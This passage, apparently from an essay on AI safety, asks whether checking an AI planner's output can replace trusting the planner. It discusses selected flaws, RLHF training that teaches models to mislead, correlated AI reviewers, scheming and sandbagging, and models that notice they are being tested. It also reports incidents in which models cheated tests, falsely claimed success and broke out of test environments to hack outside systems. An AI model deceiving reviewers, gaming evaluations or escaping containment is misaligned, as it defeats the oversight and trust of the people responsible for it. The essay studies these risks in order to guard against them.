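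Confidence isn't a reliable substitute for such a test. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* describes OpenAI's attempts at the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge in early 2026. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, but an attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

### Rejecting what nobody understands

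The most cautious policy is to reject any plan that people can't understand, however well it has done in debates and AI reviews. The policy needs a definition of understanding, because no one person will understand all 6,000 patches. A workable version might require, for each patch, a named engineer who can explain it and, for each site, another who can explain how the patches there affect one another. The planner would have to give its reasons in terms that these people already know or can learn in time.

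Such a rule would have kept the Kepler proof out of use from 1998 until at least 2014, although the theorem was true all along. It would also have ruled out ether. Surgeons began to use it in the 1840s without knowing how it worked, but they had good evidence from repeated operations that patients felt no pain and woke up. A government could make an exception for steps it can try many times on a small scale, but not for a step that happens everywhere at once.

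The rule is most useful if the planner knows it in advance. The government can ask for a plan with at most 500 patches, no more than one patch at a time on any machine, and no step that depends on unexplained reasons. At half a day per patch, 50 engineers could read such a plan in a week. Meanwhile, the other 5,500 flaws would stay unpatched, and an attacker may need only one of them to get in.

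## Persuasive plans with hidden flaws

Even if engineers can read a plan of 500 patches in a week, they may all miss a flaw in it. Suppose the plan allows five seconds for a standby pump to start, but the pump needs eight. The wrong figure could have entered the plan in three ways.

The flaw could be an *honest mistake*, made because the planner had no record of the pump's start-up time and guessed. Such a mistake is as likely to be in a part of the plan that reviewers check carefully as in a part they skip.

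The flaw could be a *selected flaw*, which survived because people approved plans that contained it. Perhaps the planner wrote 100 drafts and reviewers threw out the ones whose mistakes they noticed. Or perhaps developers trained the planner on thousands of earlier verdicts, so it stopped making the mistakes that reviewers catch and kept making the others. Either way, the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers don't look, although nobody put them there on purpose.

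The error could also be *deliberate deception*, if the planner knows the right figure and writes the wrong one because it wants the pumps to fail. This is a realistic worry, because AI models have deliberately concealed what they were doing in experiments and in real use. But even a proof that the planner was honest would rule out only deception, not the selected flaws.

### Errors planted for reviewers to find

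Experiments with planted errors suggest roughly how many honest mistakes reviewers miss. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method that had been inserted. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about two thirds. Short training courses helped only slightly.

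AI reviewers now seem to do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems found 82% to 84% of errors of a general kind. Three of the stronger systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while two open-weight reviewers found almost nothing. Nobody gave the same papers to the BMJ's reviewers, so the comparison with people is rough.

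Adding reviewers helps, but less than one might hope, because they tend to miss the same errors. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors and missed seven. If the eleven systems with published scores had missed errors independently, they would together have missed fewer than one in 6,000.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system asked about it. The equivalent in a patching plan would be a missing sentence about which pumps the engineers hadn't tested. A standing list of questions for all plans would catch this only if it included one about what the engineers hadn't tested.

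False alarms matter too, since each one uses up part of the lead. Litvak didn't measure them, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have been right, because the papers had faults of their own. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives a better idea of the rate for one AI checker. People examined 316 mistakes it flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. The same checker found only 60% of 90 planted errors.

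In all these experiments, whoever planted the errors tried to make them realistic or subtle, but did not test thousands of versions to find ones the reviewers would miss. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the flaws in a plan that had been selected this way.

### The best-looking of 100 plans

A simple calculation shows how selection produces overrated plans without any bad intent. Suppose a government asks for 100 plans and picks the one its reviewers rate highest. Each plan has a true value V, and the reviewers rate it at V + E, where E is their error. V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the reviewers overrate plans as often as they underrate them.

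The appraisals have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winning plan's expected appraisal is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. The appraisal is the sum of the true value V and the error E, which have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of it on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

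Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In their example, three options are each worth zero, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

Selection is still useful here, since an average plan is worth 0 and the winner is worth 1.77. The winner would be worth 2.51 if the reviewers never made mistakes. The harm comes from treating the appraisal as the plan's true value. If the roll-out is safe only when the true value is at least 3, a plan appraised at 3.55 seems to qualify, but the chance that it does is about 4%.

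Less reliable reviewers make the winning plan look better. If the standard deviation of their errors is 2 instead of 1, the plan's expected appraisal rises to 5.6 while its expected true value falls to 1.1. A government that compared two review teams by how highly each team rated the plan it chose would prefer the less reliable one.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods before acting on it, which in the original example means halving every appraisal. This gives the right expected value, but it requires knowing how large the errors usually are, and it doesn't reveal what is wrong with the winning plan. A new team of reviewers would appraise the winner at 1.77 on average if their errors were independent of the first team's. If both teams forget to check start-up times, the second appraisal will also be too high.

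### When more search adds nothing

With normally distributed errors, considering more plans keeps helping. If the government considers 10,000 plans instead of 100, the winner's expected true value rises from 1.77 to about 2.7. This improvement depends on very large errors being extremely rare.

Suppose instead that the chance of a plan being overrated by more than x points is 1/x, for any x above 1. One plan in 10 is overrated by more than 10 points, and one in 100 by more than 100. The best-looking of 100 plans will typically be overrated by more than 100 points, while the true values rarely differ by more than 5, so the plan with the largest error nearly always wins. The winner's expected true value is only about 0.02, and even closer to zero with 10,000 plans.

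Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when only options appraised above some threshold are accepted. They proved that if the appraisal errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of an accepted option falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails instead, the expected true value grows without limit, as long as true value has no upper limit.

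When reviewers check plans, a heavy tail would mean that a few plans are so convincing that reviewers stop checking. A brilliantly written argument might have that effect, but ordinary misjudgements of a pump's start-up time are unlikely to. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score text as a stand-in for human approval, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They add that errors are probably not independent of true value in practice, and that future reward models could have heavy tails.

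They also point out that a limit on the possible score prevents the extreme form of the problem. A plan check can set such a limit by giving only a pass or a fail, so an astonishing plan scores no higher than a good one. The risk then depends on how many of the passing plans are flawed.

Plans selected because they look promising can disappoint when carried out, and *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured this kind of disappointment in research ideas. In the study, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea for a project on language models. An AI had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which had scored the ideas beforehand, and other reviewers scored the finished projects. On a scale of 1 to 10, the effectiveness score of the AI's ideas fell from 6.00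 to 4.13, while that of the human ideas fell only from 4.83 to 4.78.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic and an automatic tournament ranked them. This selection probably explains part of the fall in scores, but not necessarily all of it, because an AI did the ranking while people gave the scores, and the second group of reviewers could see experimental results. Reviewers had at first seen a clear advantage for the AI's ideas, but after people carried the ideas out, the difference between AI and human ideas was too small to be statistically significant.

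### Training a model to be approved of

Developers also select for approval when they train a model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and training makes the answers it scores highly more likely. If people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one, training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models that are now far behind the best. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges could consult the story or run their own tests, and they earned more for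 correct judgments.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but judges accepted far more of their mistakes afterward. For the stories, the share of wrong answers that judges approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

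Later work has weakened these findings considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them and found that the training had cut off most of each story. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only score how good an argument sounded.

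When they restored the missing text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think Wen and colleagues' figures overstate its effect in ordinary training.

I think the faulty experiment is a poor model of how companies train chatbots, but it resembles the situation people worry about with plans. The model could not find the right answer, the reward model could not recognise it, and training could only make the answers more convincing. A developer could create the same conditions without a bug by training a planner on reviewers' opinions of national roll-outs that nobody has carried out.

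Selected flaws may also be hard to find by looking for signs of deceit inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model trained to sabotage its code when it saw a certain cue. The detector did little better than guessing on their own model's mistakes.

### Harder than you think

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make the fullest argument that selected flaws could defeat human review. They consider the idea of letting AI agents do more and more of the research on AI safety. Each generation of agents would help produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next, an estimate of the probability that it isn't scheming. If the assessment looked good enough, developers would deploy the new agents, which would then help assess their successors.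 Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

Their argument begins with what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because it is hard to say exactly what makes something look like a bus, but anyone can check the answer. Deciding what an honesty test shows about an AI's later behaviour is much harder to check. Developers can't safely test a powerful AI by putting it where it could cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it means. For the patching plan, a similar task would be judging what a quiet week at ten pilot sites shows about a winter storm at 10,000.

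Human researchers get such judgements wrong too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until later experiments and theory made them give it up. Science usually recovers from its mistakes in this way, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than those in human research:

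- Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
- Agents often share training data, training methods and even the same underlying network, so their errors tend to coincide.
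- There will be much more research to review, which makes connections between results harder to trace.
- Some arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow at all.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The seven omissions that every system missed in Litvak's experiment fit the third reason, even though the systems came from several companies. The fifth reason is a prediction about much more advanced AI. Bowkis and colleagues also cite the developers' own evaluations of recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

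An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose ten studies each conclude that the patching plan is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten used the same simulator of the power grid, and there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out something vital, that chance rises to at least 5%. Some shared assumptions are less obvious than a common simulator. Asking an agent to pick the few studies that matter most would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

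Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies and find problems with both. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can grade, and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Confirming that it does would require either grading the hard tasks or having a good theory of how training generalises. Developers could also use scalable oversight to split a hard task into easier parts. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to recombine parts whose errors are connected.

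They therefore mostly suggest further research. One suggestion is to have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether reviewers with AI assistance find them. Another is to have agents condense a large body of work into a few new studies, chosen to be as informative as possible, so that people have less to check.

Readers of a summary with nearly the same title, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raised two good objections. One was that people would know that AI research contains hidden errors and discount it accordingly. Millions of AI-written papers might then change minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main problem would be wasted effort, and overconfidence would be a lesser one. I find this plausible for a research field with time to spare, but less so for a government with nine months left and a plan it badly wants to believe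 in.

The other objection came from someone who works on testing machines such as robots. Engineers can list the situations that matter and count how many the tests covered, which replaces part of a vague judgement with a number. Operators could do this for combinations of pump, load and weather. The commenter acknowledged that the number would not account for any situation missing from the list.

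A developer can also choose work that is easier to judge, which fits Carlsmith's optimism about research that people can test. Anthropic did so in August 2026, when it tried automating research on failures such as deception and compliance with harmful requests. Many of these failures have public benchmarks, and the company considered the work relatively safe to automate. Writing patches is closer to this kind of work than deciding how fast to install them across a country.

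### Wording that sways the reader

The planner also explains its plan, and a persuasive explanation can make a bad plan seem more acceptable. In experiments reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), AI models and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the humans at both, while DeepSeek v3 was better only at steering people towards wrong answers.

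AI-written text isn't always persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans give their opinions on ten divisive questions before and after reading a text on each. Texts that GPT-4 had adapted to the individual reader changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. A small open model trained on persuasive arguments shifted opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than an earlier version trained only on conspiracy theories, a modest effect. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing.

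By contrast, a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, described by Dalmiere and colleagues, found GPT-4 highly persuasive. Given personal information about the people it talked to, the model had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such information. Participants talked with the model instead of reading a fixed text, which may explain some of the difference. It would be sensible to prevent the planner from talking with the people who check its plan or learning who they are.

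These experiments concern political opinions and quiz questions, and a pump engineer with a test bench should be harder to mislead. But persuasive wording can also sway AI reviewers. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language to wrong solutions to math problems. All 14 AI judges were susceptible, and they often scored the solutions higher than they deserved. A separate team could reduce this risk by rewriting the plan in a plain standard format before any human or AI reviewer sees it.

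### Are the readers already carrying out the plan?

Some critics think that separating the plan from its execution gives no protection. Showing a plan to people already affects the world, and carrying it out starts with the people who read it. If the planner can predict human reactions well enough, these critics argue, acting through people who read its plans isn't very different from acting through robots.

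The obvious reply is that someone who reads a plan can decide not to carry it out. Suppose someone asks for a plan to produce as many paperclips as possible, and the first step is to convince the operator, with a certain argument, that paperclips are the best thing in the world. The operator reads this, recognizes the attempt at manipulation and doesn't carry out the plan.

Critics answer that a competent planner would never write that step. If the manipulation would fail once people read it, the planner can foresee this and omit it. If it succeeds, the operator won't want to stop. A skilful attempt would probably consist of choosing which facts to mention and which comparisons to draw, rather than appear as a step.

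This answer assumes that the planner chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which isn't true of every planner. A program could search for plans that would produce many paperclips if people carried them out, or for plans that would produce many paperclips if people *read* them. Only the second search would favor a plan because it manipulates the reader. Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps fits the first kind, which doesn't take the reader's reaction into account.

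The distinction is sound, but training can erase it. If developers reward any plan that seems likely to work, the planner will propose effective plans that nobody would want to carry out. If they reward only plans that readers would be happy to carry out, the planner also learns to win readers' approval, and manipulation is one way to do that. Penalising every manipulative plan that people notice would still leave the ones they miss, so training can select for hidden manipulation just as it can for other hidden flaws.

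Whether a plan works partly through its effect on the people who read it depends largely on how the developer trained the planner. Developers can reduce this effect by rewarding plans for how they perform in simulations and small trials instead of how they impress a reader. In Wen and colleagues' study, models trained on whether their answers were correct misled people far less often when they were wrong. Developers can also keep the final reviewers' verdicts out of the training data. One commenter suggested a formal test for manipulation, which checks whether reading a plan would, on average, make the operator more favourable to later plans. This test would require a trustworthy prediction of the operator's reactions.

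A scheming planner may still try to influence its readers, but the government can limit its means of doing so. An operator who receives only a table of sites, patches and dates sees very little that could persuade them, but also gets no explanation of why the hospital comes last.

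## How much a passed check proves when the planner is not trusted

If the table of sites, patches and dates passes every check the government can run, the chance that the plan is sound still depends on both how good the checks were and who wrote the table. This is a problem for the argument that the government can check the plan instead of the AI, because that argument was meant to make the author irrelevant.

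### What a pass is worth

Three numbers settle the matter. Before anyone checks the plan, it has a probability p of being sound. A sound plan passes the check with probability a, and a flawed one with probability b, the false acceptance rate. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a plan that has passed is sound with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The top line counts the sound plans that pass, and the bottom line counts all the plans that pass. Here are three illustrative cases in which 95% of sound plans pass (a = 0.95):

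| Planner and check | p | b | Chance that a passed plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly trusted planner, ordinary check | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Untrusted planner, flaws hard to see | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Untrusted planner, near-perfect check | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

In the second case, 475 of every 500 sound plans pass, but so do 300 of every 500 flawed ones. A pass therefore raises the government's confidence from 50% to 61%, after a check that may have taken months. The first case looks much better, mainly because the government was 90% confident before the check.

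A passed check proves less when the planner is untrusted, because both p and b depend on the planner. A malicious planner writes fewer sound plans and is better at hiding the flaws in its plans. Training on human approval can raise b without any bad intent, since the flaws that remain are the ones reviewers overlook. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a further dependence when one AI model grades another, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. So nobody can measure b once for a given checker and use that figure for every planner.

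A near-perfect check removes most of this dependence. With b at 0.001, a passed plan is still sound 99% of the time even if p falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If only one plan in 100 is sound, though, that drops to 91%, and if the planner never writes a sound plan, every plan that passes is flawed. Carlsmith also warns of *sandbagging*, in which a scheming AI deliberately withholds good work. A perfect check would then protect the government from sabotage but leave it without a plan.

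It is also very hard to show by testing that a check is near-perfect. To be 95% confident that it passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 flawed plans, engineers would have to test it on about 3,000 flawed plans and see it catch them all. The flaws would have to be as well hidden as the planner's own, and nobody has such a collection. A formal proof that a patched controller never writes outside its 64 bytes can provide the needed certainty, but only about that property. A check can replace trust in the planner for properties like this, but for the rest of the plan, such as the pace of the roll-out, a pass only adds to whatever trust the government already had.

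### Adding more reviewers

Checking a plan several times lowers b only if the reviewers don't all miss the same flawed plans. If five reviewers each pass 60% of flawed plans, their errors are independent, and all five must approve, b falls to about 0.08. In the second case above, a passed plan would then be sound 91% of the time instead of 61%, although the five would also reject more than a fifth of the sound plans. If the other four miss exactly what the first one misses, b is still 0.6.

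How independent are AI reviewers in practice? Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

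n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which comes to 3.5 for this panel. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be worth only about five independent ones.

The strongest models did worse on this measure. Hossain and colleagues formed a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On these figures, when one of the three is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time.

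Choosing models from different companies therefore gives less protection than one might hope. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that a panel of nine judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions; if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one question in the whole set.

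These were judgements of short texts. The overlap could be larger or smaller for plans, and a test with planted flaws would measure it. A government will probably gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another reader. A test bench will detect a pump that takes eight seconds to start, though not that the schedule leaves a hospital until last.

### Bob's alibi

Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which judges work by its output, from *process-focused* evaluation, which judges it by the process behind it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics (output-focused) or look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it (process-focused). A plan check is meant to be purely output-focused.

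One of Carlsmith's examples suggests that checking only the plan is harder than it sounds. A police investigator believes a detailed, consistent alibi from a suspect called Bob, partly because few people could invent so much detail without contradicting themselves. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it easily, and the same story would prove almost nothing. The investigator has examined only the story, but its value as evidence depends on an assumption about Bob. In terms of Bayes' rule, b is low for ordinary liars and close to 1 for a superintelligent one.

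Code review has the same weakness. A manager's review may catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss bugs the employee is trying to hide. The review can still be adequate if the manager has separate evidence that the employee is honest.

Carlsmith describes two main sources of such evidence. One is studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Developers might train a planner on simple patches, test it on moderately difficult ones that engineers can still grade, and use the result to estimate how it will do on patches that nobody can grade. This fails if a scheming planner behaves well wherever people can grade it. The other is looking inside the system. If developers could tell what an AI was trying to do, they would have good evidence of a sincere attempt even when they couldn't judge the result.

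How much process evidence people need depends on the kind of work. People can measure some work with a number, such as how many known holes remain open. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, experiments or mathematics can settle most disputes. People can evaluate a third kind, *conceptual research*, only by thinking and arguing about it, at least until it is too late. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

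Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last for generations. He expects cybersecurity to be easier to evaluate than the conceptual parts of AI safety research. That should make the patching plan easier to check, but the plan also involves some futurism. Engineers can test whether patched pumps survive a winter load, but they can only argue about whether attackers will strike early if they see a fast roll-out coming.

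Even work that people can test needs stricter checking when it comes from a scheming AI, because scientific review has rarely had to withstand much deliberate sabotage. Carlsmith is frightened by the idea of getting safety research out of scheming AIs and would first look for another plan. If developers did try it, he would want it to be temporary.

### Why a successful test needs an argument

It may seem that a good enough experiment makes both kinds of evaluation unnecessary: if the plan works when people try it, they need neither understand it nor trust its author. *Automation collapse*, a 2024 post from the Safety Cases team at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, disputes this for AI systems that do safety research. It compares three ways of using AI to develop a method for training safe models:

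- People write the method and let AI fill in details that they are confident can't make it unsafe.
- AI writes the method, and people judge it only by how the resulting models do in experiments.
- AI writes the method, and people read it and the AI's reasoning as well as looking at the results.

Relying on experiments alone spares people from having to follow the AI's reasoning, but they still need some reason to believe that an unsafe model would fail the experiments. There are two ways to get one, and each turns the experiments-only approach into one of the other two approaches. The experimenters could work out what the AI did and why the resulting models ought to be safe, but then they are reading the method after all. Or they could show that the whole arrangement, including the AI researcher, the computers it works on and the final tests, would reliably catch an unsafe result. They would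 then have designed a safety method of their own and let AI fill in the details. That method may be good, but it needs as much scrutiny as any other method that people write.

As one commenter put it more simply, people can learn about a process by inspecting its design or by running it and watching its output, but either way they need an argument that connects what they see with safety. For a plan check, this is the argument for a particular value of b.

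A patched controller that rejects an overlong message on the test bench will almost certainly reject the same message at a waterworks, because the same code runs there. A pilot without outages is much weaker evidence against sabotage, because the government has little reason to think sabotage would have caused outages so early.

Another commenter asked why reading the method doesn't fail in the same way, since people also need grounds for trusting their own reading. The objection has some force, and the post accepts that AI-written arguments will be hard to read. It recommends deciding in advance who will read them and what evidence those readers will require.

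The post's most practical advice is to look for a version with less automation. A simpler arrangement is easier to analyse and secure, and a weaker AI may be able to do the work. For example, a government could permit only one kind of patch, such as adding a length check to incoming messages, and use the planner just to find where it is needed. Engineers could then study that one change thoroughly, but the system couldn't make any other kind of repair.

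### Ruling out scheming first

A developer can take a middle course between trusting the planner and trusting only the check. It establishes only that the planner isn't scheming, and people then check the plans for honest errors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) helps to show how much less this requires than handing over all the important decisions to AI systems. A full handover requires that the systems aren't scheming, and also that they are aligned and competent on messy work that nobody can check well. The middle course replaces that second requirement with a plan check. It also allows trust to vary by task, so the government could rely on the planner to find security flaws while people set the pace of the roll-out.

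Suppose there is a 10% chance that the planner is scheming. If it is, it sabotages every plan, and 60% of the sabotaged plans pass the check. If it isn't scheming, 90% of its plans are sound, and the check passes 95% of the sound plans and 20% of the flawed ones. A plan that passes then has a 91% chance of being sound, and about three quarters of the remaining risk comes from scheming.

| What the government does first | Chance that a passed plan is sound |
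|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.91 |
| Cuts the false acceptance rate for honest errors from 20% to 2% | 0.93 |
| Cuts the chance of scheming from 10% to 1% | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.99 |

To bring the chance of scheming down from 10% to 1%, the developer needs evidence that is 11 times as likely from a planner that isn't scheming as from one that is. If every non-scheming planner passes a set of tests, a scheming one must pass no more than about 9% of the time. If schemers pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only from 10% to about 8%.

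That standard is hard to meet because current models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

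A quick experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour a lot. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and a model can act this way without any long-term hidden goal. Still, a government that saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often the model cheated without that line.

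A developer could instead try to show that the planner can't scheme effectively. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) propose five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of how well it understands its own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability, but those models are now well behind the best, and a planner able to design a national roll-out may be too capable for this argument to apply.

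Developers already write cases for the weaker claim that their models are probably not hiding dangerous goals. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The case draws on experience with earlier models, how the company trained the current ones, and direct assessments of them. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". According to the report, incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

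Outside reviews help, but they leave gaps that matter to a government with a new planner. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak, and its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, a record that a newly trained planner lacks. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to its *Scheming research* page, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models, but this is reassuring only if those models were safe enough.

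The second half can fail even if the first succeeds completely. Bowkis and colleagues are the main critics here because their argument assumes from the start that the AI isn't scheming. If 60% of a well-meaning planner's flawed plans get past reviewers, instead of 20%, the 0.97 in the table falls to 0.93. The check therefore has to catch the errors this planner makes, and a rate measured on ordinary human slips is not enough.

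Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring performance on such work using finished research that is too recent for the AI to have seen in training. For patches, a government could collect software updates from the past few months, some of which later caused outages, and have the planner write roll-out plans for them. It would then measure how often reviewers approve a plan that would have led to the same outage. The reviewers must not know the history either. Few cases would be suitable, so the estimate would be rough.

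### Accidents before the plan is finished

In the discussion of Wentworth's garage fusion generator, one commenter imagined asking an AI to design microscopic robots and getting a booby trap that looks like the requested plan. To avoid this, people must either be confident that the AI is really trying to produce what they asked for, or understand the plan well enough to tell the difference. The commenter thinks getting that confidence amounts to solving the whole alignment problem, and finds relying on understanding the plan "awfully fraught". These two options correspond to a high p and a very low b, respectively.

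The second accident happens while people are still waiting for the plan. They think the AI is working on the design, but it is breaking out of its computer and taking over the world. No plan check can prevent this, because there is no plan to check yet.

The commenter argues that a very difficult plan requires new ideas, and that an AI can find them only by behaving like an agent. It has to decide what to read, set itself smaller goals and pursue them, for instance by studying the chemistry of boron. This is harmless as long as the AI only reads and thinks. But more computing power would also help with the chemistry, and the AI could get it by seizing other people's machines. The commenter knows of no method that guarantees a powerful agent will stick to the harmless steps. Like Yudkowsky's argument about the air conditioner, this one is weaker for plans that need only a long search.

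Milder versions of the second accident have already happened. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models had left a secure test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In the most serious one, the model tried to obtain money and online accounts that it needed for its next step. This resembles the commenter's example of a side trip into chemistry, except that the model's detour was not harmless.

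Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did. It blames the break-ins on recklessness and biased reasoning, because the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. This is a problem for the middle course, because a developer could have correctly shown that these models weren't scheming and the break-ins would still have happened. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the worst case, because it concluded from that reasoning that the whole thing was a simulation.

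So the government has to contain the planner as well as check its plan. A planner that only reads and writes is easier to contain than one that must experiment, and the patching plan requires experiments. Its first step is to demonstrate that an attacker could use each flaw, so the planner needs something to attack. Engineers can give it copies of the pump controllers on machines with no outside connection. They should test for themselves that the machines are isolated, because in all four of Anthropic's incidents the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

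## How long each route takes

The argument's second premise is that containing the planner and checking its plan takes less time than validating the planner, but the developer still has to finish before the lead runs out. A government has to wait for a new check whenever the planner submits a plan or anyone changes one. After the first validation, it has to wait for another only when the developer retrains or replaces the model.

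### 120 days against 180

Suppose, for illustration, that auditing a plan takes 30 days, one plan in four passes, and validating the planner would take 180 days. The government would need four audits on average, or 120 days, so checking plans would save it two months.

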